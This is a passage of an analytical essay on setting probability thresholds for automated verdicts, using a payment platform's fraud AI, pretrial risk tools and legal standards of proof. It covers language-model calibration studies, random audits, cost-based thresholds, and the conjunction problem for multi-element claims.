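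A formula fitted on one kind of case may also fail on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* with AI judges, most of them small open models. Corrections carried over from another task did harm 34% of the time, compared with 9% for corrections fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new task. So a platform that expands from card fraud to refund disputes should label some refund disputes. Sixteen may be enough to improve the estimates but are far too few to show that the improved ones are right.

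### Groups that attract more scrutiny

A tool's likelihood ratio can differ between groups. Many pretrial tools add up recorded markers such as earlier arrests and missed court dates, and people in heavily policed neighbourhoods collect more of them. Pollanen proved that this can lower the best precision a tool can reach for the more heavily policed group, a limit called the "surveillance ceiling".

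The proof assumes that both groups offend at the same rate and that the tool flags anyone whose number of markers reaches a cut-off. It also assumes that the markers are independent and equally common among future offenders in both groups. The groups differ only in that people who will not offend have more markers in the more heavily policed group. More of these people reach the cut-off, while the share of future offenders who reach it stays the same, so the likelihood ratio is lower for that group. The ratio between the two groups' false-positive rates grows exponentially with the number of markers the tool counts.

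In Pollanen's worked example, the tool counts ten moderately correlated markers. Each appears in the records of 15% of non-offenders in one group and 35% in the other. The tool flags 62.4% of future offenders in both groups, but it flags 1.1% of non-offenders in the first group and 14.8% in the second. At a base rate of 3%, its flags are right 64% of the time in the first group and 11% in the second.

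The sixfold gap depends on invented inputs and on using one cut-off for both groups. A higher cut-off for the second group would normally improve precision there but miss more offenders. Heavy policing may also add markers to offenders' records, which offsets part of the effect, but in Pollanen's variation the gap only narrows to about fivefold. In real data from Broward County, COMPAS wrongly flagged 14.2% of Black defendants who did not reoffend violently and 4.9% of white defendants who did not, and the Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors on average. Unequal policing would produce that pattern, but so could other differences between the groups.

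The same thing could happen on the payment platform. If its staff review accounts from one country more often, innocent customers there will build up more past alerts, and an AI that counts alerts will rate them as more suspicious.

Calibrating the estimates separately for each group doesn't equalize false findings either. For example, suppose every estimate in two groups of 100 people is either 0.2 or 0.8, and all are exact. In the first group, 50 people are at 0.8, and a threshold of 0.5 catches 10 of the 50 innocent people, or 20%. In the second, only 20 people are at 0.8, and the same threshold catches 4 of the 68 innocent people, or 6%. As Pollanen recounts, Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that an imperfect tool cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates across groups whose base rates differ. The operator has to decide which kind of equality matters more for the verdict.

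### One person belongs to many groups

Testing by group raises the question of which groups to use. An account holder may be a new customer, a seller of phones and a resident of a small town. If the fraud rates in those groups are 5%, 30% and 1%, all three rates are correct for their groups, but none is obviously this person's probability of fraud. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which John Venn raised in 1866.

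Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can belong to several equally narrow classes, and gives the example of Charles Shonubi, whom officers arrested at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in his digestive tract. At sentencing, an expert for the prosecution used data on 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport to calculate a 99% chance that Shonubi had carried at least 2,090.2 grams on his seven earlier trips. But Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and data on toll collectors would have led to a very different estimate.

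Hardly anyone would choose toll collectors as the reference class, but saying what makes a class the right one is harder. James Franklin would define the right class by every feature that the data show to be relevant to the outcome. Edward Cheng treats the choice as one between statistical models, since too broad a class hides real differences and too narrow a class makes chance variation look like a pattern. Christian Dahlman also considers fairness, because a class based on ethnicity might be statistically informative and still put its members at an unjust disadvantage.

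A model with hundreds of features has the same problem. Its reference class is in effect everyone who gets the same score, and two calibrated models can give the same person 0.6 and 0.9 because they group people differently. Narrower classes contain fewer cases, so the operator soon has too few to check them. A sensible test is to score the same accounts with several reasonable models and count the people whose scores fall on both sides of the threshold.

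### How well calibrated are language models?

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) is the study closest to a legal verdict. Saka, who works at a legal AI company, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the facts of 200 European Court of Human Rights cases, half of them violations, and asked for the probability that the court had found a violation. The models ranked the cases fairly well, with AUROC scores of 0.83 and 0.85, but a simpler program that only weighs word frequencies scored 0.84. The models' calibration errors were about 0.16 and 0.21, large enough to put many cases on the wrong side of a threshold. Saka then combined the models' readings of individual facts using a formula that started from the court's usual violation rate of 89.8%. That base rate was wrong for this evenly balanced sample, and the calibration error rose to about 0.46.

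Other studies from 2026 mostly find overconfidence, but its size varies widely. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six companies' flagship models on questions about a folder of financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98% stated confidence and was right a little over 80% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the folder held only the relevant files. The study used just 41 questions, each asked three times, and an audit found that some of the study's conclusions depended on what the grading program counted as correct.

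A single model can also be better calibrated at some probabilities than at others. *Jev in Medicine* (2026), a test on medical questions, found OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol overconfident by 8.4 to 16 percentage points on average. In one of the reported results, the model's answers with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 were right only 41.1% of the time. A payment platform with a threshold of 0.75 would have reason to check its own model's calibration in that range, because those probabilities are above its threshold.

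Models can also be underconfident. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found that GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were too low on specialist exam questions. A rule that referred every answer below 0.90 to a person would have referred 37 answers in Spanish, of which only three were wrong, and 45 in English, of which only four were wrong. An operator who assumed that language models are overconfident and lowered all of the model's estimates would have made this problem worse.

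Good calibration is possible. *GLiDE* (2026) reports a calibration error of 2.0% for the GLiDE decision model, while nine other leading models on the same ranking were overconfident by 2.5 to 10.5 points. The test is the developers' own, and even here GLiDE's error ranged from 1.8% on language tasks to 7.5% on knowledge questions.

An operator should repeat its own test whenever the model changes, because newer models do not reliably give better probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Five did worse than a model that guessed at random and stated its true chance of being right. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's more recent models in the test.

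Some systems must predict conduct instead of establishing facts, and their accuracy depends on how people set up the model. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models on prediction-market questions without letting them search for information. On events after their training, the models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, only slightly better than the 0.216 from predicting the same base rate for every question. More elaborate systems do much better. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best are now about as accurate as the top human forecasters, although the human baseline dates from 2024.

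In these results, the size and even the direction of the error change with the model, the task and the part of the probability scale. The payment platform therefore can't take a correction from them and has to test the model on its own cases.

### What the operator sees after launch

Once the system is in use, the operator learns the truth about only some of its decisions. Victims may complain when the platform leaves a fraudster's account open, but if it closes an innocent person's account, there is no later activity on the account to reveal the mistake.

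Courts have the same problem with bail, because they see who reoffends only among the defendants they release. Pollanen treats this as the strongest objection to the likelihood ratio bound. If judges detain the most dangerous people, the true base rate is higher than the one observed. A higher base rate lowers the required likelihood ratio, which weakens the argument, although Pollanen says it makes the analysis more conservative. Pollanen's better reply is that doubling the base rate to 6% still leaves a required ratio of about 16, well above what current tools reach.

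Appeals do not reliably measure the error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those whose accounts were closed. With a threshold of 0.75, the platform closes 300 accounts, 45 of them belonging to innocent people, so 15% of its closures are wrong. If 30 of the innocent people and 30 fraudsters appeal, and the platform decides every appeal correctly, it reverses half of the closures appealed. If only nine innocent people know how to appeal, it reverses nine of the 300 closures and may conclude that its error rate is 3%. Appeals also don't show how much fraud the platform missed, because fraudsters who kept their accounts will not appeal.

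People also change their behaviour once they know the threshold. Suppose 80 of the 160 fraudsters at 0.8 learn to split their payments so that the AI scores them at 0.6. The group at 0.8 now contains 80 fraudsters and 40 innocent people, a true rate of 67%, while the group at 0.6 contains 260 fraudsters and 120 innocent people, a rate of 68%. The two scores now indicate almost the same likelihood of fraud, even though the software hasn't changed. The share of closures that are wrong has risen from 15% to 20%, because the innocent people had no reason to change how they paid.

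A single model also repeats its mistakes. Human reviewers have different blind spots, but an AI that misreads one bank's refund codes as signs of fraud will do so for every customer of that bank. Checking its work with a second model helps less than it might seem, because models' errors tend to be correlated. In the prediction-market study, the average correlation between models' errors on the same question was 0.62 for events after training, although some of that must come from events that would have surprised anyone.

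Repeated mistakes also reduce the information in a sample. If 200 audited cases come in clusters of ten similar ones, and errors within a cluster have a correlation of 0.5, the sample provides about as much information as 36 independent cases. The operator should therefore spread an audit over many banks, countries and types of payment.

### Random audits

To learn its true error rate, the platform has to investigate a random sample of all its verdicts, including accounts it left open. It should draw the sample regardless of who has appealed, and keep the selection unpredictable so that fraudsters cannot prepare for it. The investigators should establish the facts themselves without seeing the AI's estimate, because checking only whether the AI's decision looked reasonable would measure their agreement with the AI rather than its accuracy.

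Suppose the platform decides 100,000 cases a year in the same proportions as before, closing 30,000 accounts and leaving 70,000 open. It investigates 200 accounts from each group.

| Verdict | Accounts audited | Errors found | Estimated error rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 200 | 30 innocent | 15% | About 10% to 20% |
| Left open | 200 | 74 fraudsters | 37% | About 30% to 44% |

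Because the platform sampled closed accounts more heavily, it has to weight the two rates by 30,000 and 70,000, which gives an overall error rate of about 30%. It can also sample extra cases near the threshold or from small groups, as long as it records each case's chance of selection and adjusts for it.

An audit can also help set the threshold. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a method that uses a random sample of human-labeled cases to choose when an AI judge may issue a verdict. With high confidence, the method keeps the judge's error rate below a level the user picks. This guarantee assumes that later cases resemble the sample. Fraudsters who adapt will break that assumption, so the platform would have to keep drawing new samples.

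When the system predicts future conduct, investigating the past is not enough, because closing an account prevents the event that would test the prediction. The platform could leave open a small random share of the accounts it would otherwise close, limit what each could lose, and track the outcomes. It would have no similar justification for closing low-risk accounts at random. Courts can sometimes test predictions without running an experiment. Pollanen cites a study that used the nearly random assignment of defendants to stricter and more lenient judges, and found that releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by about half a percentage point.

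The investigators will make mistakes too. When Guo and colleagues examined cases where Jev confidently disagreed with the official answer, they found faults in three benchmarks that changed the answers. A second investigator should therefore recheck the cases where the first one and the AI disagree most strongly, along with a random sample of the rest, because rechecking only the disagreements would bias the results in the AI's favour. Some cases will stay unresolved, and the platform should not count them as correct. If the investigators find 30 innocent people among 200 closed accounts and cannot settle another 20, the error rate in the sample is between 15% and 25%.

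## Set the threshold from the costs of error

Random audits show the platform how often its verdicts are wrong, but not how much each kind of mistake matters. Once someone has put a number on the harm of a false finding and of a missed one, simple arithmetic gives the threshold.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that an account holder committed fraud, F the cost of closing an innocent person's account, and M the cost of leaving a fraudster's account open. If the platform closes the account, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it leaves the account open, the expected cost is p × M. Closing is the better choice when

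p × M > (1 − p) × F

Dividing both sides by M and by 1 − p gives

p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side is the odds that the person committed fraud. The platform should therefore close the account when those odds exceed the cost of a false finding divided by the cost of a missed one. Solving for p gives the threshold itself:

threshold = F / (F + M)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to express them in dollars.

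| Cost of a false finding compared with a missed one | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 |
| 3 times | 0.75 |
| 9 times | 0.9 |
| 19 times | 0.95 |
| 99 times | 0.99 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits John Kaplan (1968) and Alan Cullison (1969) with starting this way of analysing trials. It suggests that a ratio of 9 might suit criminal cases and a ratio of 1 might suit civil cases.

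The formula also works in reverse, so a threshold of t implies a cost ratio of t / (1 − t). A platform that closes accounts at a fraud probability of 0.3 is therefore treating a wrongful closure as less than half as bad as a missed fraudster, though its managers may never have compared the two errors.

### Counting the benefits of correct decisions

So far the calculation includes only the harm from mistakes. *Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971) describes Kaplan and Cullison's fuller model, which also assigns values to correct decisions, so that convicting or acquitting a guilty person and convicting or acquitting an innocent one each have a value. The court convicts when the expected value of convicting is higher than that of acquitting. The rule keeps its form, but F becomes the value of acquitting an innocent person minus the value of convicting one, and M becomes the value of convicting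 a guilty person minus the value of acquitting one.

This can move the threshold a long way. Suppose a wrongful closure costs an innocent customer $900 and a missed fraudster steals another $100. The ratio is 9, so the threshold is 0.9. But if closing a fraudster's account also lets the platform return $200 to earlier victims, the right decision about a fraudster is worth $300 more than the wrong one. The ratio falls to 3 and the threshold to 0.75, so the 200 people at 0.8 now lose their accounts.

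The designer must avoid counting the same money twice. If the $900 already includes income the customer would have earned through the account, that income is not an extra benefit of keeping it open.

### The best threshold for the 1,000 accounts

The next table applies three cost ratios to the platform's cases. The unit is the cost of one missed finding, so at 9 to 1 the total cost in the first row is 9 × 165 + 80.

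| Threshold | False findings | Missed findings | Cost if errors are equally bad | Cost at 3 to 1 | Cost at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 165 | 80 | 245 | 575 | 1,565 |
| 0.75 | 45 | 260 | 305 | 395 | 665 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 420 | 425 | 435 | 465 |

Harm in each column is lowest at the threshold that the formula gives. In this example, setting the threshold too low multiplies the harm more than setting it too high. If wrongful closures are nine times as bad and the platform uses 0.5, it does more than three times as much harm as necessary. If the errors are equally bad and it uses 0.9, it does about 1.7 times as much as necessary.

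The platform doesn't need to know the ratio exactly. Closing the accounts at 0.6 is worthwhile only if the ratio is below 1.5; the limit is 4 for those at 0.8 and 19 for those at 0.95. Two managers who put the ratio at 6 and 12 would therefore both close only the 100 accounts at 0.95, so they don't need to settle their difference. If they put it at 3 and 5, they would disagree about the 200 accounts at 0.8 and might prefer to send those cases to a person.

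All of this relies on the estimates being right. If only 80 of the 100 people at 0.95 had committed fraud, then at a ratio of 9, closing all 100 accounts would cost 180 and leaving them open would cost 80, so the platform would do better to close none of them.

### Why a threshold of 0.9 does not produce Blackstone's ratio

Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer looks like a ready-made cost ratio. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi and colleagues treat judges' statements of the principle as estimates of how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, and calculate the threshold that minimises expected social cost. A ratio of 10 gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91.

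The ratio of missed findings to false ones depends on the probabilities the AI assigns as well as on the threshold. With a threshold of about 0.9, the platform has 84 missed findings for every false one, rather than the ten one might expect. If a better AI put 500 people at 0.95 and 500 at 0.05, the same threshold would produce about 25 errors of each kind. The threshold ensures only that no more than 10% of closures should be wrong, and that no more than 90% of the accounts left open should belong to fraudsters.

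Blackstone's ratio makes sense as a judgment about how bad each error is, but using it as a target for the number of each error would do harm. To miss ten fraudsters for each innocent person it punished, the platform would have to close the top group's accounts and about 132 of the 200 at 0.8, chosen at random. False findings would rise from 5 to about 31, and missed fraudsters would fall from 420 to about 314. If a false finding is ten times as bad as a missed fraudster, and each missed fraudster counts as 1, total harm would rise from 470 to about 628.

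### What judges and jurors mean by "reasonable doubt"

Judges who apply the criminal standard disagree too much to give a designer a single ratio to borrow. Judges' average of about 90% implies a ratio of 9, but the ten New York judges whom Weinstein polled gave figures from 76% to 95%, which imply ratios from about 3 to 19. The platform would close 300 accounts with a threshold of 76% and at most 100 with a threshold of 95%.

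Jurors' answers vary even more. Rita Simon and Linda Mahan's *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971) reports a survey that asked judges to translate "beyond a reasonable doubt" into a probability. According to *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, a third of the 1,200 judges replied, averaging 8.9 out of 10. A group of 69 Illinois jurors averaged 7.9. For preponderance of the evidence, the judges averaged 6.1 and the jurors 7.3, so the jurors saw little difference between the civil and criminal standards. In a 1996 study, 480 adults eligible for jury service put the prosecution's burden at only 61%, which implies that a wrongful conviction is about 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

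English surveys suggest the opposite. Judges in England tell jurors to convict only if they are "sure" of guilt. McKeown, Keane and Stares (2025), in *Comprehension of "sure" as the description of the criminal standard of proof*, analysed answers from 1,152 people eligible for jury service. According to New Law Journal's *How sure is ‘sure’ enough?* (2026), 76% thought they had to be absolutely certain, and 51% thought any doubt at all required an acquittal, while 10% thought "probable" was enough. Only 5% correctly identified both the level of probability and the kind of doubt meant by the legal standard. Earlier research by the legal scholar Michael Zander found that about half the public wanted 100% certainty before convicting (New Law Journal, *How sure is ‘sure’?*, 2026).

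Someone who means that literally treats a wrongful conviction as infinitely worse than a wrongful acquittal, and could hardly ever convict. Probably few people mean it literally. The surveys asked how certain a juror should be, which people can answer without thinking about how bad either mistake would be. A platform that copied the average answer would adopt a cost ratio that few respondents had considered.

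### How language models apply these words

There is much less evidence about how language models apply the same phrases. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tested simulated jurors on JuryBench, a set of controversial criminal cases with varied juror profiles and defendant backgrounds. The simulated jurors tended to keep their early impressions, a defendant's emotional statement could help or hurt the defense, and ideology or affinity with the defendant influenced verdicts. These results describe what sways a model, but they don't establish how probable guilt must be before it returns "guilty".

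UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) offers an anecdote on that point. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as jurors in a robbery case that law students acted out. The 17-year-old defendant had stood behind the victim while another student demanded money. ChatGPT leaned towards conviction at first, but after the models exchanged arguments, all three acquitted because the evidence did not prove that the defendant shared the robber's intent. In the real case behind the exercise, a judge had convicted the defendant and an appeals court had upheld the conviction.

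Some of the models reported confidence of about 0.55 and a position of "undecided". The philosopher Matthew Kotzen objected that someone who is 55% sure of guilt should acquit under the criminal standard, not remain undecided. The models may have misapplied the standard, or the number may not have been a probability of guilt. One staged trial can't show which explanation is right or whether the real judge was wrong.

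A designer can avoid the problem by asking the model only for a probability and using ordinary code to compare it with the threshold. If the model has to apply a verbal standard itself, the operator should run the same case files under "more likely than not" and "beyond a reasonable doubt". If the verdicts barely change even in cases with middling probabilities, the model is not applying the standard.

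### Tribe's objection to numerical standards

Tribe thought that numbers would damage criminal trials even if the arithmetic were correct. A juror who convicts at a 0.95 probability of guilt openly accepts a 1-in-20 chance of punishing an innocent person. Tribe suspected that this was immoral in itself, but based the argument on what a trial expresses. Tribe wanted jurors to seek as much certainty as they reasonably could, and saw a vast difference between tolerating one wrongful conviction in a hundred, despite every effort to avoid it, and telling juries to aim for that rate. A public that watched courts accept measured risks might care less about wrongful convictions and feel less safe from them.

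Tribe also thought that numbers distract people from what is hard to measure. In one of the article's examples, a palm print on a knife supports a 0.997 probability that the defendant used it to kill someone. That probability doesn't cover whether the defendant meant to kill, which a murder charge requires. The payment platform could make the same mistake if its AI estimated whether payments were fraudulent but ignored whether the account holder knew about the fraud.

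Defenders of numerical standards reply that vague wording also harms people. Pi and colleagues point out that two defendants with identical facts can get different verdicts because their jurors understood "reasonable doubt" differently. Judge Richard Posner was comfortable with probabilities in investment and science but doubted that they would help a jury deliberate. Ross notes that vagueness can be an advantage because it lets a judge or jury fit the standard to the case.

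Software needs a number either way, and concealing it would hide the risk to innocent people without reducing it. Tribe's objection is also weaker against the platform's designers than against a jury, because Tribe was somewhat more hopeful about using mathematics to design rules than about using it to decide a case.

Part of the objection still applies. Tribe complained that a court with an acceptable error rate tells the accused that it would rather risk a mistake than demand better proof. The threshold formula has the same gap, because it compares only closing the account with leaving it open and omits the option of investigating further. With F at $900 and M at $100, closing an account at 0.95 has an expected cost of 0.05 × $900, or $45. If an inquiry that would settle the matter costs less than $45, the platform should make it before closing the account.

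### Should the threshold change with the stakes?

A more serious case needs a higher threshold only if the harm from a false finding grows by a larger factor than the harm from a missed one. Kaplow (2012) argues in *Burden of Proof* that high stakes make both errors worse. Wrongly convicting someone of murder is worse than wrongly convicting someone of theft, but letting a murderer go free is also worse than letting a thief go free. If both harms are ten times greater, their ratio is the same, and so is the threshold.

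The costs of error may well differ between sellers on the platform. If a wrongful closure is twice as bad as a missed fraudster for hobby sellers, and nine times as bad for traders who live off their accounts, the thresholds for closure are 0.67 and 0.9. At a fraud probability of 0.8, the platform would close a hobby seller's account but not a trader's.

The two sellers could fairly object that the same evidence led to different verdicts. A platform that measures harm in dollars also risks giving its largest customers the most protection, though losing $200 may hurt a poor seller more than losing $2,000 hurts a big shop. English law keeps one criminal standard for all offences, and McKeown and colleagues conclude that judges should always tell jurors that it doesn't vary. American judges seem to agree in practice. When Simon and Mahan asked them about 14 crimes, the judges' figures varied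 only slightly from crime to crime.

A sensible compromise is to vary the threshold with the verdict's consequence for the person, and to apply the same threshold to everyone who faces that consequence. Delaying a payment, for example, would require a lower probability than closing an account.

### Deterrence and lawful conduct

Kaplow disagrees more fundamentally with the usual standards, because he thinks the threshold should depend on how it changes behaviour. Those standards are based on how likely it is that the person before the court did wrong, with everyone's behaviour taken as given.

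Lowering the threshold slightly raises the expected penalty for people who commit fraud, and some of them will stop. It also raises the expected penalty for honest people whose conduct might look suspicious, and some of them will give up worthwhile activities, which Kaplow calls chilling. For example, an honest trader might stop accepting large foreign orders. The best threshold depends on how many people in each group would change their behavior, and on how much harm or good that behavior does. The platform should require very strong evidence if a low threshold would scare off many honest traders and the frauds are small and hard to deter. It should accept much weaker evidence if the frauds are ruinous and easy to deter, and honest people have little to fear.

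The table of 1,000 accounts assumes 515 fraudsters at every threshold, although a platform that lets 420 of them keep their accounts may attract more. A stricter threshold can even lead to more false findings. Suppose each reported fraud starts an investigation, and 5% of investigations end in closing an innocent person's account. With 1,000 reported frauds, there are 50 false findings. If a higher threshold cuts the rate to 4% but weakens deterrence so that reported frauds rise to 1,500, there are 60 false findings.

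Kaplow's approach also casts doubt on some popular measures of success, such as precision. A platform that deterred all fraud would have a precision of zero, because any account it still closed would belong to an innocent person.

Kaplow acknowledges that the facts needed to make recommendations are not readily available, and few operators know how many honest customers a threshold drives away. The argument also depends on the assumption that the aim is to maximise social welfare. Someone who thinks that punishing an innocent person is a wrong in itself will not accept a lower threshold just because it deters others from fraud. The platform can still use part of the argument by starting with the cost ratio, then tracking fraud attempts and how many honest customers leave whenever it changes the threshold.

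The cost formula fits better when the platform closes an account to prevent future fraud. Kaplow compares decisions about future conduct, such as licensing a drug, with choosing a medical treatment. A sensible doctor considers how dangerous the disease is and how much harm the operation would do. The doctor doesn't operate whenever a disease is more likely than not, or follow a rule that it is better to leave ten sick patients untreated than to operate on one healthy person.

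### Who should set the costs?

Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, argues that the choice of numerical thresholds is an institutional matter, not a defect in probabilistic reasoning. It therefore matters which institution chooses. The parties to a court case don't choose the standard of proof. The Supreme Court decided it in *E.M.D. Sales*, and neither the employer nor its workers could substitute a more convenient one. A payment platform, by contrast, accuses its customers, judges them and bears some of the losses, so it has an interest in where the threshold is set.

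Suppose each missed fraudster costs the platform $300 in refunds to victims. Each wrongful closure costs it $30 in lost fees and costs the innocent customer $870. If the platform counts everyone's losses, a wrongful closure costs $900 and a missed fraudster $300, so the threshold is 0.75. If it counts only its own losses, a wrongful closure costs $30, and the threshold falls to about 0.09. All 1,000 accounts are above that, so it closes them all, 485 of them wrongly. Compared with a threshold of 0.75, this saves the platform $64,800 and costs innocent customers an extra $382,800.

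The incentive is worse if the platform may keep the money in closed accounts, because it can then profit from a false finding. If victims bear the losses and the platform earns fees on fraudulent payments, the platform gains instead by closing too few accounts.

Kaplow observes that public enforcers and private litigants can have motives other than the public good, and that requiring stronger evidence makes it harder for officials to abuse their power. The same reasoning supports a minimum threshold for companies that gain from their own verdicts, even if their cost estimates would justify a lower one. It doesn't show who should set that minimum. A regulator can weigh the interests of customers and victims but may know little about the business, while an industry body knows the business but shares its interests.

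The company should at least count losses to other people and record the ratio it used, so that an outside reviewer can compare that record with the software. If the company says that wrongful closures are three times as bad as missed fraud but its system closes accounts at a fraud probability of 0.6, that threshold implies a ratio of only 1.5.

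## Combine probabilities when a claim has several disputed parts

A threshold is easy to apply when the AI gives one probability for the whole accusation, but many accusations have several parts, which lawyers call the elements of a claim. Before closing an account, the payment platform might have to show both that the payments were fraudulent and that the account holder, rather than a hacker, made them.

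Suppose the AI gives each of the two elements a probability of 0.7. If they are independent, meaning the truth of one doesn't change the probability of the other, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The platform has then proved each element on the balance of probabilities, but its whole claim is more likely false than true. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described this conjunction problem in 1977, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it among the most widely discussed objections to legal probabilism.

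The problem gets worse with more elements. If three independent elements each have a probability of 0.6, the probability that all three are true is only 0.216. The probability required for one element also depends on the probabilities of the others. *Varieties of Legal Probabilism* (Stefaniak and Urbaniak, 2018) gives the example of a plaintiff who must reach 0.51 on the whole claim. If the first element has a probability of 0.8, the second needs about 0.64, but if the first is at 0.6, the second needs 0.85.

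### When the parts depend on each other

The general rule for two elements A and B is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Schwartz and Sober argue in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (2017) that legal scholars exaggerate the conjunction problem by assuming that the elements of a claim are independent. A careless driver is more likely than a careful one to have caused the plaintiff's injury. If carelessness has a probability of 0.7, and causation has a probability of 0.9 given carelessness, the probability of both is 0.63. Some elements also entail others. Nobody can breach a duty of care without owing one, so proving the breach also proves the duty.

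Dependence can also lower the joint probability, as in the platform's case. Suppose hackers make only fraudulent payments, so any honest payment came from the account holder. The AI gives a 0.7 probability that the holder made the payments, but that includes a 0.3 probability that the payments were honest, so the probability of fraud by the holder is only 0.4.

| How the second element depends on the first | Probability of the second if the first is true | Probability of both |
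|---|---|---|
| The first guarantees the second | 1 | 0.70 |
| The first makes the second more likely | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Independent | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| The first makes the second less likely | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The AI should therefore estimate how likely it is that the holder made the payments, assuming they were fraudulent. Multiplying two separate estimates is safe only when the elements are independent.

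### Test each part or the whole claim?

One response to the conjunction problem is to test each element separately, without multiplying their probabilities. Lazic sees no reason to compute the joint probability if the law requires only that each element meet the standard. But this can produce verdicts that are probably wrong. If both of the platform's elements have a probability of 0.6 and the assumption about hackers still holds, the probability is 0.4 that the payments were honest, 0.4 that a hacker made fraudulent ones, and 0.2 that the holder committed fraud. Both elements pass a threshold of 0.5, so the platform closes an account whose holder is 80% likely to be innocent.

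The alternative is to apply the threshold to the whole claim. With two equally strong, independent elements, a plaintiff then needs a probability of about 0.71 on each. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, finds it odd that a defendant can raise the standard for the first element by disputing a second. This is less odd if the standard is meant to limit wrong verdicts, because each disputed element is another way for the claim to be false.

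Schwartz and Sober remove the contradiction by holding that the plaintiff must prove the claim as a whole as well as each element. They find that jury instructions in most American jurisdictions fit this reading, though forms that ask jurors about each element separately leave some doubt. They also know of no study showing that juries give verdicts to plaintiffs who prove each element but not the whole claim.

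Another advantage of whole-claim testing is that it does not depend on how a drafter divides the claim. Schwartz and Sober point out that if the probability that a driver negligently injured someone is 0.6, it stays at 0.6 whether the jury's instructions list two elements or four, provided the same facts are in dispute. The platform's threshold is set by the consequences of being wrong about whether the holder committed fraud, so the platform should compare the probability of fraud with that threshold.

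### Cheng's ratio test

Cheng would drop the 0.5 threshold instead. In his account, a civil court compares the plaintiff's story with the defendant's and picks whichever is more probable. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the plaintiff wins when

P(plaintiff's story given the evidence) / P(defendant's story given the evidence) > 1

The 0.5 threshold follows only if the defendant's story is just that the plaintiff's is false. Cheng thinks juries expect more. In his example, a plaintiff claims that the other driver was speeding and that the crash caused a neck injury. The defendant can win in three ways, and Cheng compares each one separately with the plaintiff's story. If both claims have a probability of 0.7 and are independent, the comparison looks like this:

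| Story | Probability |
|---|---|
| Speeding, and the crash caused the injury | 0.49 |
| Speeding, but the injury was there before | 0.21 |
| Not speeding, but the crash caused the injury | 0.21 |
| Not speeding, and the injury was there before | 0.09 |

The plaintiff wins because her story is more than twice as probable as any single rival, even though the three rivals have a combined probability of 0.51. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Urbaniak's objection that Cheng never compares the plaintiff's story with the possibility that at least one of its elements is false, which may be more probable.

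Cheng's defence is that the law lets a party combine possibilities within an element but not across elements. The defendant may say "I was not speeding" without naming an exact speed, but may not say "either I was not speeding or her injury was old". The result then depends on how the law divides a claim into elements. If it treated "negligently injured the plaintiff" as a single element, the defendant could combine all three stories and win.

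Cheng's test also relies on the elements being independent, as Stefaniak and Urbaniak point out. In the platform's case with both elements at 0.6, fraud by the holder has a probability of 0.2 and each of the two rival explanations has 0.4. The platform would win on each element but lose under Cheng's test. The test's verdict on the whole claim therefore doesn't always agree with the verdicts on its parts, though in this case it protects the account holder.

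### Choosing the more plausible explanation

The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo also want courts to compare stories, but without numbers. Under their theory, called relative plausibility, a court asks which side's explanation better accounts for the evidence as a whole, considering factors such as coherence, simplicity and fit with background knowledge. In a civil case, the side with the better explanation wins. The court doesn't multiply the probabilities of separate elements, so the conjunction problem does not arise in the same form.

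Pardo defends the comparison with an example in which the plaintiff's story has a probability of 0.4 and the defendant's has 0.2. The plaintiff loses under a 0.5 threshold, though her story is twice as likely. Pardo thinks this wrongly gives the defendant the benefit of all the possibilities that neither side described. *Common Sense on Standards of Proof* reaches a similar comparison by a different method. The court starts with no belief either way, builds up belief and disbelief in a fact as evidence comes in, and compares the two at the end, leaving any remaining belief uncommitted.

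Hunt and Mostyn (2019), in *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding*, reply that English law also asks whether the winning story is likely enough in absolute terms. They cite *The Popi M* (1985), in which shipowners blamed the loss of their vessel on a collision with an unidentified submarine. The House of Lords held that this explanation was too improbable to count as proved, even if it was the best one offered. Allen and Pardo regard the case as an absurd outlier.

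Lazic argues that the two camps are answering different questions. He borrows the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs and how it performs it. Sorting numbers is a task, for example, and a particular sorting procedure is one way to do it. On this view, relative plausibility describes the court's task and probability provides a method for doing it. If judgments of plausibility meet some basic consistency requirements, comparing two explanations amounts to comparing their probabilities.

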